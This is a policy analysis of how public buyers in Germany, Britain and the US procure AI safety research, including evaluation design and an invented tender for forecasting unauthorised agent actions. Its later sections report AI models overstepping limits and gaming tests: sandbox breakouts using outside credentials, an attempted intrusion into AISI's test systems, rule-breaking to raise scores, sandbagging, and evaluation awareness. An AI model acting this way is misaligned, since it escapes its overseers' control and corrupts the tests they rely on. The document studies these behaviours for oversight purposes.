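- **Maps from aerial images.** Software turns pictures into vector data, meaning points, lines and areas that a computer can edit. It then simplifies them to the German standard for maps at a scale of 1:50,000, a problem that remains largely unsolved.
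- **A map chatbot.** A user asks, for example, whether a map shows any medical facilities and where they are.

Analysts now do most of this by hand, which is slow in an emergency. The chatbot's accuracy is also a safety matter, because if it misses a hospital, an officer planning an operation may not know to avoid it.

The Cyberagentur chose PCP because it allows risky research outside the normal procurement rules. The agency pays the full cost of the work, and suppliers keep the right to exploit their results, as is usual in a PCP. Full funding makes it harder to see what the suppliers gave up in return for those rights, which is the central question under the state aid rules.

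The Cyberagentur's announcements don't include a budget for HEGEMON. In HSK, another of its staged competitions, the agency offered each of two remaining projects up to €10 million for the longest phase, but HEGEMON may be much smaller.

### Four teams that test one another

The Cyberagentur calls the design "everyone against everyone". Each team submits its models and benchmarks to a separate platform, which the agency operates with the IT company GISA. The platform tests every model on every team's benchmarks under identical conditions and publishes the results on a leaderboard. If all the teams cover all three tasks, as dida does, one round produces 48 scores, because four models are tested on four benchmarks for each task. Teams also attack one another's systems and defend their own.

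The Cyberagentur's *Europe’s path to a more transparent application of foundation models* sets the main tests at months 9, 20 and 36. dida began in November 2025, so these should fall in about August 2026, July 2027 and late 2028. dida expected to report its first milestones in July 2026, but neither it nor the agency appears to have published results from the first test. The agency says the first two tests are for teams to compare and improve their work, and does not mention dropping any teams.

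A neutral platform ensures that the models run under the same conditions, but the competitors still write the questions. A team gains by writing a benchmark that favours its own model over the others. For example, four equally good models might each score 70 on a fair benchmark. If one team writes an unfair benchmark on which its own model scores 90 and the other three score 60, while the other teams write fair ones, that team averages 75 over all four benchmarks and its rivals average 67.5. Leaving each team's own benchmark out of its average narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The first team then averages 70 and its rivals 66.7, because the unfair benchmark still counts towards their scores.

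The Cyberagentur judges the benchmarks separately from the models. Judging the benchmarks is the hardest part of the programme because there is no reference for how good a benchmark is. Staff from the Bundeswehr, BSI and ZITiS are probably the best check, since they can tell whether the reports and maps that score highly are ones they would use.

The design also has an advantage over TrojAI's. NIST and its partners had to think of every trick themselves, whereas in HEGEMON each team has a motive to find weak points in its rivals' models. But all four teams start from models that other companies trained, and if they pick the same one, none of them gains by exposing a weakness that its own entry inherited.

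dida plans to judge models on five criteria: performance on the task, security against manipulation, trustworthiness, cost, and strategy. Strategy includes whether Germany could keep running and adapting the model without foreign infrastructure. A model could therefore lose points for depending on an American data centre even if its maps were the most accurate.

The Cyberagentur concedes that the teams may find no adequate test for some systems, since every benchmark is specific and finite. This problem will be worse by the final test, three years after the start, because the authorities will then be choosing among models that did not exist when the teams wrote their first benchmarks. Revising the benchmarks between rounds should help.

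The benchmarks are likely to be more useful than the adapted models, which newer models will soon overtake. They are also the part the market was least likely to supply, because a company in California has little reason to test how well its model draws German military maps. The Bundeswehr could have ordered such tests directly from one institute, but would then have had only one view of what makes a good test. None of the three authorities has publicly promised to adopt the results.

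### Britain as an early customer

Sovereign AI is a British government unit that invests in AI start-ups. Its R&D Procurement Scheme pays them to develop technology for public bodies. In spring 2026 the government asked firms for their views on an £80 million scheme with contracts of up to £5 million, according to Stotles' *Request for Information*. By the launch the budget had grown to up to £100 million, and contracts ranged from £250,000 to £10 million, though Sovereign AI expected most to be around £1–3 million.

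Only start-ups and small or medium-sized firms registered in the UK and developing AI there can apply. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) sets no minimum for turnover, net assets or cash reserves, which removes the obstacle that the Commission's expert group found in ordinary tenders. A firm that cannot afford to wait for payment may get part of it in advance. Sovereign AI's staff, the departments involved and independent technical experts assess the bids.

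Sovereign AI calls the work "pre-commercial R&D", but it starts later than a PCP usually does. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* calls for "demonstrator-stage" technology, which is past early research and ready for trials in real operations. A PCP reaches that point only in its final stage. The later start lowers the risk of failure and also means the firm has already decided what to build.

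Firms keep the intellectual property. According to the spring notice, the government would keep the right to use what it had paid for, partly to comply with procurement law, and did not aim to profit from it. A PCP divides rights similarly. The published terms do not describe stages in which rival suppliers face the same test and the weakest are eliminated, so in that respect the scheme is closer to a single round of America's SBIR programme.

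Under the scheme, which the unit advertises as "Government as your customer", the government buys a trial. The spring notice described the result as a proof of concept and "not a final commercial solution". A department that wants the product after the trial still has to find the money to buy it.

### Judging the risks of AI agents

Three of the first four challenges concern the health service, defence and the efficiency of public computing. The fourth, with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is about AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for a way to manage risk that chief information security officers, who are responsible for an organisation's digital security, can use to decide about "specific agents in specific contexts". The method should be based on evidence, run automatically if possible, and cover both cyberattacks and failures that interrupt an organisation's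 work. Firms can also, or instead, offer ways to make particular agents less risky through their design, monitoring and controls.

A hospital might want an AI agent to read staff e-mail and order supplies. An outsider could e-mail it hidden instructions to change a delivery address, or the agent could misread a request and cancel an order for oxygen. A tool of the first kind would estimate how likely such events are and how much harm they would do, given what the agent is allowed to do. A tool of the second kind might block any change to an order until a person approves it.

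This functional specification does well to name the user and the decision that the tool must support, and to leave the method to the firm. However, it gives no measure of success, and one would be hard to find. Serious incidents with any single agent should be rare, so the buyer may learn very little from a trial. If a tool estimates that each of 20 agents has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, the most likely outcome is no serious incidents. If the true risk is 5%, there will still be none in 36% of such trials. The NCSC would learn more by attacking the agents, or by giving the tool some agents in which it has planted weaknesses, as TrojAI's testers did with their models.

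The challenge also has two aims that can conflict. It is meant to lower risk "while supporting agentic adoption and innovation at pace", and the government hopes it will help agents spread through the economy. Sometimes the best advice for a security officer is not to deploy an agent at all. A firm that wants further contracts from a unit set up to promote AI companies has some reason to build a tool that seldom gives that advice. The NCSC's involvement is a partial safeguard, because its job is security.

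Sovereign AI will prefer solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. This could help a good method spread well beyond government, although a firm that gives away its method must earn money from related services.

### The first awards

The government announced the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, and neither came from the agent challenge. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the defence company Arondite won £3.1 million to let the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on British computers. It aims to halve the cost per unit of output.

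By then the scheme's budget had risen to £180 million, so these awards make up less than 3% of it. The next round opens on 7 December.

Arondite's project could also improve safety, since a ministry that can change models easily can drop one that proves unreliable. But the government bought it for flexibility, and the contract's effect on the company's direction is doubtful. The Royal Navy and two other British formations already used the platform that Arondite will extend, and the firm had tripled its staff to 80 in 2026. Doubleword had already tripled the efficiency of AI models on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. Like the European suppliers in the 2019 survey, the firms the scheme picked were doing well without it.

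### Buying research on the most advanced models

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the most advanced AI models and buys outside help to do so. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), which uses the institute's earlier name, announced a plan for a framework agreement worth £19.5 million over three years. Under such an agreement, a buyer admits a group of suppliers once and then orders work from them as needed.

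The institute wanted evaluations, research, tests, code and studies with human participants. The topics included chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, crime, persuasion and deception, autonomous systems, and red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. It did not want firms that deploy, integrate or license AI, work that other government contracts already covered. The early notice was meant to test the market and did not oblige DSIT to hold a tender.

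The institute has bought similar work through a separate contract. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists Rethink Priorities UK as the supplier of £5 million of research and evaluations. In the contract notice, DSIT describes the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

The institute buys these expert services for its own work, which avoids the problem that left TrojAI's detectors without a customer. Such purchases do less to create rival solutions. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a separate contract that the department signed for a centre that will speed up the development of new testing tools.

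### An arena for agents that meet strangers

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in Britain, is spending £49.8 million on a programme called Scaling Trust. It covers interactions between AI agents belonging to different people, such as agreeing on a price, when neither side can trust the other. The programme funds basic research and open-source tools, with about £10 million for an arena for testing them.

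ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought one partner to build and run the arena, initially for one year and for up to three. In each session, every agent gets a task and a set of security policies, such as a rule not to reveal its owner's budget. ARIA scores each agent on how well it completes the task (utility) and follows its policies (security). Some entrants only attack, trying to make another agent break its policies. Anyone in the world can enter.

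ARIA wants both scores because either is easy to maximise alone. For example, an agent that refuses to talk to anybody leaks nothing but is useless. Plotting the scores separately also preserves information that a single figure would lose. Suppose that one agent completes 90% of its tasks and respects its policies 60% of the time, while another completes 60% of its tasks and respects its policies 90% of the time. Multiplying the two figures, as TrojAI did to score its repairs, gives 0.54 for both agents, although a bank should clearly prefer the second.

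The arena uses prizes, while HEGEMON uses contracts. ARIA provisionally planned to award £250,000 a quarter, split among the active challenges, and £1 million for each season. Entrants pay for their own work unless they hold a research grant from another part of the programme, but the arena can attract far more attackers than a buyer could hire. ARIA chooses the challenges, so competitors do not design their own tests, and it can add or retire challenges each quarter as agents improve. It planned to launch the arena in October 2026.

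The results are to be public, eventually including the session transcripts. Publishing them will help both researchers who study how agents fail and people who want to attack agents outside the arena. ARIA plans an independent safety committee to advise on matters such as when to disclose a weakness and whether a challenge might teach agents harmful skills.

### What each buyer means by safety

The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, and the English versions of the Cyberagentur's announcements switch between the two. The British programmes use separate words, but they mean different things by them:

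| Purchase | What should be safer | Who judges the results | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEGEMON | Security authorities that rely on AI reports and maps | The teams' own benchmarks, on a neutral platform, with advice from users | Not published |
| Agent challenge | Organisations that put AI agents to work | Government departments, in trials | A share of £180 million |
| AI Security Institute framework | The public, from misuse of the most advanced models and from autonomous ones | The institute | £19.5 million planned |
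| Scaling Trust | People whose agents deal with other people's agents | An open contest with attackers | £49.8 million |

HEGEMON, the agent challenge and Scaling Trust all aim to make AI safe enough to use more widely. ARIA suggests that secure dealings between agents may be a prerequisite for artificial general intelligence. Only the institute is buying knowledge about dangers without also trying to increase use. Research meant to increase use tends to concentrate on problems that put customers off, such as hostile e-mails and wrong maps. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may fully satisfy its user, and only the institute's purchase, of the four, covers that danger.

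All four examine models after a developer has trained them. The institute's research includes ways to reduce the risks it finds, but none of the four involves asking a supplier for a better way to align a leading model during training. Nor did TrojAI, although it funded methods for looking inside a model. HEGEMON and the arena score what a system does under observation, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could score well in both. The institute's list includes "persuasion and deception", which may or may not cover models that deceive their testers.

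HEGEMON, the agent challenge and Scaling Trust also leave out the agents that AI companies use for their own research. Those agents do not need approval from a customer's security officer and do not have to enter an arena. None of the German criteria cover harm from a system that works as intended. For example, an accurate map of a foreign town is as useful for choosing targets as for delivering aid, and its benchmark score is the same for both uses.

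## Writing a safety goal into a research contract

To steer frontier AI through pre-commercial procurement (PCP), a public buyer would need a safety goal that it can state as a functional requirement and test after each stage. It would also need AI companies to adopt the results, which depends on the buyer's bargaining power. Safety goals vary widely in how well they meet the first condition.

### Which goals a buyer can test

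A goal suits a functional specification if the buyer can describe success without naming a method, put rival solutions through the same test, and see partial progress early enough to drop weak suppliers. Four common aims of AI safety research compare as follows:

| Research aim | What a buyer could test | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Whether hired attackers can copy a model from a working computer cluster | Good |
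| Prediction of agent failures | Forecasts against what agents then do | Good |
| Tools that examine a model's internal workings | Whether a tool finds faults that testers have planted | Partial |
| Methods for aligning systems more capable than today's | Only stand-ins, because the systems do not exist yet | Poor |

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a buyer could require a cluster to train a large model at 90% of normal speed while a team of attackers, given six months and an ordinary employee's passwords, fails to get the weights out. Suppliers could respond with new chips, encryption or limits on how fast data can leave the building. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gives secure clusters as an example of research with clear technical milestones and suggests advance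 market commitments for such work. However, a failed attack proves only that one team could not get in, and a foreign intelligence service would have more people and more time.

The buyer can test tools that look inside a model by planting a fault and seeing which tools find it, as TrojAI's testers did with hidden triggers. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an "auditing game" that compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The buyer knows the right answer in such a contest only because someone planted the fault, so a tool might learn to recognise traces of the planting and still miss a fault that developed by itself in training.

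The fourth aim is the hardest to put into a contract. A buyer could use a stand-in, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one, but nobody knows how well success there would carry over to systems that are better than their human supervisors. Models trained not to cheat sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which introduces lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A supplier's method that made a system better at hiding its cheating might therefore get the same score as one that made it honest. Grants suit this kind of work better. According to AISI, its Alignment Project funds 60 projects that way and had £27 million in total funding by February 2026.

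The safety goals that are easiest to specify are not the ones companies neglect most. An AI developer loses its main asset if someone steals its model weights, so it already has a strong reason to protect them. Kraprayoon argues, however, that defending against hostile states takes years of research, which companies may not coordinate without a clear customer. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for basic research on how models behave or on what happens when many agents interact. Predicting agent failures falls in between, because companies study it for their own products but have less reason to publish forecasts that outsiders can check.

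### An invented example: forecasting unauthorised actions

In this hypothetical procurement, a national cybersecurity agency and several ministries want AI agents to handle e-mail, files and purchases. Before giving an agent access, they want to know how often it will act without permission, such as by using a password it happens to find or deleting records that block its task.

The buyers ask for a tool that takes an agent and a description of a setting, including its tasks, software and written permissions. The tool must predict the share of sessions in which the agent will take at least one unauthorised action. One supplier might run the agent thousands of times in a simulated office. Another might study the model's internal activity, and a third might compare the setting with a database of past incidents.

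The buyers then run each agent in settings that the suppliers have not seen, and compare the forecasts with the observed rates. If an agent took an unauthorised action in *k* of *n* sessions and the tool had forecast a rate of *f*, its score for that setting is

−[*k* ln *f* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *f*)] / *n*

where a lower score is better. On average, a supplier does best by forecasting the true rate. If that rate is 4%, a forecast of 4% scores about 0.168, while forecasts of 1% and 10% both score about 0.19. This is the cross-entropy measure that TrojAI's managers dropped because teams spent their time adjusting probabilities. Here an accurate probability is what the buyers want, so the adjusting is useful work.

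To pass, a tool must beat a simple rule that always forecasts the average rate from earlier settings. The buyers care more about underestimates than overestimates, so they also reject any tool whose forecast is less than a third of the observed rate in more than one setting out of 20.

The budget is €20 million, spread over 18 months:

| Stage | Length | Suppliers | Payment to each | Total | Test |
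|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 months | 8 | €0.3 million | €2.4 million | Rough forecasts for 20 hidden settings |
| Prototype | 6 months | 4 | €1.6 million | €6.4 million | 60 new hidden settings, two agents |
| Field test | 9 months | 2 | €5.6 million | €11.2 million | Forecasts for real work in public offices |

These shares (12%, 32% and 56%) are within the ranges that Bos recommends. The four suppliers that leave after the first stage together cost €1.2 million, or 6% of the budget. Each finalist receives €7.5 million in total. Even the design stage ends with a measured result, so the buyers do not have to judge suppliers on paper designs alone.

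The €20 million pays only the suppliers, so the buyers need more money for testing. The second test runs each of two agents for 1,000 sessions in each of 60 settings, a total of 120,000 sessions. At €5 a session, that costs €600,000. The cost does not rise with the number of suppliers because the same observed rates are used to score them all.

The buyers need that many sessions because small samples give poor estimates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If one tool had forecast 12% and another 34%, both forecasts would be consistent with the result. Rare failures need even more sessions. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 sessions, testers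 need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Suppliers' tools need testing on agents the suppliers have not seen, as well as in hidden settings. Anthropic ran several of its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tool that was trained on Mythos 5 and predicted the same rate for its successors would have overestimated Mythos 5.2's rate more than twelvefold. The buyers should therefore collect each supplier's finished software and then test it on an agent released afterwards.

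In the field test, each finalist submits its forecasts before the agents start work in the ministries. Staff then review the logs for unauthorised actions, but they will miss some. If the true rate is 5% and reviewers catch four-fifths of the cases, the observed rate is 4%, and an accurate forecast looks 25% too high. The buyers can estimate this error by planting a few known violations in the logs and counting how many the reviewers find.

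### Suppliers that build for the test

Once payment depends on a score, suppliers will look for the easiest way to raise it. Suppose the people who write the settings always put the stray password in a text file on the desktop. A tool could then forecast well by counting text files but be useless in a real ministry. TrojAI's contractors similarly fitted their detectors too closely to the published models, without intending to cheat.

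In this procurement the tool may also cheat, because some suppliers will build it on a language model. According to AISI, during one of its tests that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. A forecasting tool with internet access could likewise search for the observed rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found leading models broke the rules to raise their score at rates between 0.8% and 62.8%, depending on the model.

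The buyers can defend themselves by keeping the settings secret and running the suppliers' software offline, as NIST did for TrojAI. They should use each set of settings for one review, publish it afterwards so that suppliers can learn from it, and write a new set for the next stage. Each new test needs careful work, because a faulty one can lead the buyers to reward the wrong supplier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the organisers of an earlier reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, kept only tasks that at least two untrained people had solved. The buyers would similarly need people to agree on which actions the permissions forbid in each setting.

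A separate test team should write the settings, since a supplier that writes its own can favour its own tool, as HEGEMON's teams could. The team also has to be independent of the AI under test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluate those same models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own test. The team can avoid this by writing its software with a different company's model, or by hand.

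If the team draws every test setting from office work, a tool can do well on hundreds of hidden examples and still fail in a hospital. The best remedy is to have several public bodies contribute settings from their own work, and to keep one kind of workplace out of the first two stages.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In a British test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figure comes from work that AISI published on 2 December 2026. AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

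A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audit looked for cases in which a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

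OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. The models' ranking was more consistent than their scores, as those that did well in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

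This is good enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but the invented procurement needs the actual rates. If agents break rules in 6% of simulated sessions and 3% of real ones, a supplier that relies on simulation will forecast twice the true rate. The buyers would not notice the error until the field test, because their own observed rates in the first two stages would also come from simulations. This is the strongest reason to spend more than half the money on the field test and to give two suppliers a chance to correct their tools.

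Testers can also make simulations harder to recognise. AISI says it has built a tool that imitates the environments in which companies use their models. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the responses of any software the new model uses. Small inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the simulation, and OpenAI expects a test that fooled one generation of models to look artificial to the next. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to run their tests in ways that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming (Apollo Research, 2026). A buyer could copy that requirement into its contracts.

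The buyers should count a forbidden action as forbidden whatever the agent believed. Some people would discard any result from a model that thought the situation was unreal, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They re-created the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people, and found that it often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test is harder to interpret, because the buyers learn little about what the agent would do otherwise.

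### Tests that go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games whose rules a player has to work out while playing. It was meant to be hard for AI and manageable for people. Soon after its release in March 2026 the best models scored under 1%, as ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported on a personal blog. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

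| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rise took about six months, a third of the length of the hypothetical procurement. If a buyer had written "solves 30% of ARC-AGI-3" into a contract in March as an ambitious final target, an ordinary commercial product would have reached it before the second stage ended.

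A forecasting target stays useful longer than a target for ability, because the suppliers have to predict what current agents do, and the buyers can replace the agents at every review without changing the specification. The suppliers' knowledge does go out of date, however. If new agents fail in ways that nobody has seen before, such as by working together to get round a restriction, a database of old incidents will be of little help, and the settings will have to change too.

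The test setup can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup at the time, because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept the reasoning, shortened old material instead of cutting it off, and reported a score above that of Opus 5. ARC Prize now lists two setups, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. A safety contract has to specify the test setup in advance. For unauthorised actions, the sensible choice is to test each agent with the software and permissions it would have in the ministry, even if its results are then harder to compare with published ones.

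Shorter stages let a buyer correct its tests more often. But three-month stages would mean six reviews in 18 months, and suppliers would spend much of their time preparing for them. Rare failures also take a long time to appear in real use, as OpenAI points out, so the field test would not serve its purpose if it were much shorter than nine months.

Buyers could also run a small open call alongside the main competition, much as the Air Force ran open topics alongside its conventional ones. The next important AI safety failure may be one that no official has thought to describe. A buyer might set aside a further €2 million for teams that can demonstrate a new kind of agent failure and a way to detect it. Reviewers could not compare these teams on a common test, but the best findings could supply new settings for the main competition's test, so that it covers more than the failures buyers already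 feared.

### Paying to check companies' claims

Since 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid companies to let it find out whether their plans would work. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is meant to determine whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run and build. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot. DARPA divides the work into three stages:

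| Stage | What the company does | Maximum payment | Companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a design for a useful machine | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Sets out its research plan, the risks and the prototypes it needs | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Works with government testers to show that the machine can be built and will run as intended | $300 million | 6 |

Stage A takes six months and Stage B a year, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). The programme looks like a PCP, but DARPA insists that it is not a competition. The agency judges each company on its own merits, sets no fixed number of places in the next stage, and accepts that every company might fail. Companies join at different times and move at their own speed. In March 2026 DARPA opened a new Stage A for companies it had not funded before and was particularly interested in distinct approaches, according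 to its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). Staggered entry suits a fast-moving field better than a single call for tenders, which shuts out companies that are not ready by the closing date.

The checking is unusually thorough. In 2025 dozens of experts led by DARPA visited the company PsiQuantum, where they reviewed its designs, watched live demonstrations and tested individual components. Outside laboratories do part of the checking. University of Maryland's *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract* (2026) describes an award of up to $34.8 million over four and a half years, more than the budget of the invented procurement. But under the same contract, the university's researchers will also look for new uses of quantum computing with a leading company in the field. A buyer of AI safety tests should keep testing separate from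 the search for new uses.

Early reports on the programme distinguished it from development funding. The Quantum Insider's *DARPA is Planning to Expand Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* described it as offering independent evaluation and no direct money for technology. The distinction is less clear at the later stages. PsiQuantum's latest agreement, worth $125 million, will also help the company invest in its own facilities. IonQ can receive up to $300 million through 2029 if Congress and DARPA keep providing the money. If all six companies in Stage C received the maximum, the stage would cost $1.8 billion.

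It is too early to know how strict the checks are. In April 2025 the programme's manager, Joe Altepeter, did not expect any company to get through all three stages, according to Biometric Update. By October 2026, four of the 11 companies that had entered Stage B a year earlier had reached Stage C, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum from an earlier pilot programme. The other seven were still in Stage B. The programme's managing director increasingly expects that someone will succeed by 2033, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. The field may have advanced that fast, but DARPA has so far mostly judged plans, and no company has yet delivered the machine that would confirm its judgments.

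A public buyer could use the same method with an AI developer. The developer would make a claim, for example that its agent takes unauthorised actions in fewer than one session in 10,000, and open its systems to government testers in return for payment. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the testers would have to observe about 30,000 sessions with no violations. At €5 a session this would cost €150,000, which is very little compared with the sums in the quantum programme. The hard part would be making those sessions resemble real work closely enough that the agent did not treat them as a test. DARPA's inspectors do not have this problem, because a quantum computer performs the same whether or not it is being tested.

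## Whether public buyers have leverage over frontier AI companies

A public buyer with a testable safety goal still has to get AI companies to act on the results of the research it buys. The case for steering these companies through procurement assumes that the sums on offer are large enough to matter, that capable suppliers will bid, and that those suppliers can study the most advanced models. It also assumes that AI companies will adopt what the suppliers build, and that the buyer will continue to want safety.

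### How far €20 million goes

The hypothetical procurement of forecasting tools had a budget of €20 million. A laboratory that spends €2 billion a year, a conservative estimate for the leading companies, would spend that in less than four days. NASA had far more influence over SpaceX because it paid about 47% of the cost of developing the company's cargo service. To pay the same share of that laboratory's budget, a public buyer would need about €940 million a year.

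Even a much larger contract may not change a company's policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use, the company refused and lost the work.

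Public buyers can still influence a small field with a modest budget. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants governments to fund verification technology, which would let one company or country check how another uses its AI chips. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on this, and considers the technology too far from a commercial product for industry to develop alone. At €250,000 a year for each person, €20 million would employ another 50 people for 18 months, doubling the number working on it.

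A public buyer can influence the firms that make safety tools much more easily than it can influence the companies that make frontier models. But the tools affect frontier AI only if those companies use them.

### Who would bid

The leading AI companies know their models best, but a prototype contract of €1.6 million would hardly interest them. In a European PCP, they might also have to license their results to rivals and could lose ownership of any they did not use. Kraprayoon points out that much of the expertise is in universities and start-ups, which are more likely bidders. TrojAI attracted several university groups, and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already evaluate models.

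Extra funding cannot produce experienced researchers in 18 months. If a buyer doubled the budget of a field of 50 people, the first result might be higher pay for the same 50. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, along with short posts for researchers who would run fast grants, costing around $40 million a year. These measures would take several years to help, so a buyer should expect few good bids at first and let new suppliers join later, as DARPA does in its quantum programme.

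The price of equipment is another obstacle. According to the Institute for Progress, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing verification technology tens of millions. A supplier in the invented procurement would receive €1.9 million by the end of the second stage, which is not enough to buy one rack. The institute suggests shared test hardware, partly donated by AI companies and cloud providers. A public buyer could offer such hardware to all its suppliers, which would also make their results easier to compare.

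AI may ease the shortage of specialists. The institute reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers, when each had five to seven days. A small firm that rents such models could do more with fewer specialists, but it would depend on the companies whose products it was checking.

A government could also pay the AI companies directly. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST, to have this power. CAISI could subsidise computing for a company's alignment researchers, or pay a company to monitor its models more closely. These payments could influence models during training, which the German and British purchases did not. But the government would give up competition between suppliers and have few alternatives if a company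 did poor work. The institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. That budget would also have to cover 184 staff.

### Access to the most advanced models

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, first made in 2024, continued on updated terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see everything a model can do.

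The government has access to the models that few outside researchers can match. The announcement mentions evaluators from other parts of government but not private contractors. CAISI could still run a supplier's tool on the models, as NIST ran TrojAI's sealed detectors, without showing the supplier the models or the developer the tool.

Suppliers would have little time for testing. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The second test in the hypothetical procurement needs 60,000 sessions for each agent, or 2,000 a day for a month. That is feasible, but a supplier whose software crashed in the first week might not get another chance to run it. Tools that read a model's internal activity would need deeper access still, and NIST's announcement does not state whether developers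 provide it.

The government has also kept its testing framework confidential. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports objections from smaller laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. Some secrecy is sensible because a company that knows the exact tests can prepare its model for them, but suppliers cannot build tools for a test without knowing its rules. The government could publish the rules and keep the individual test cases secret.

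A British procurement could go through the AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models. European buyers would have to make their own arrangements, and most ministries and hospital groups have nothing similar to offer suppliers.

Kraprayoon suggests that companies in a research consortium contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would get early use of the results and full commercial rights. The government could use the results for its own purposes without limit. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it also gives them a say in what the researchers study. A company might readily share a model for work on hostile e-mails but be less willing to share it for work on whether the model deceives its developers.

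Suppliers could do much of the early work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and researchers can examine in full. A government body could later run the finished tools on closed models. But the Institute for Progress estimates that open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading closed ones, and behaviour can change a good deal in that time, as it did between Anthropic's successive Mythos models.

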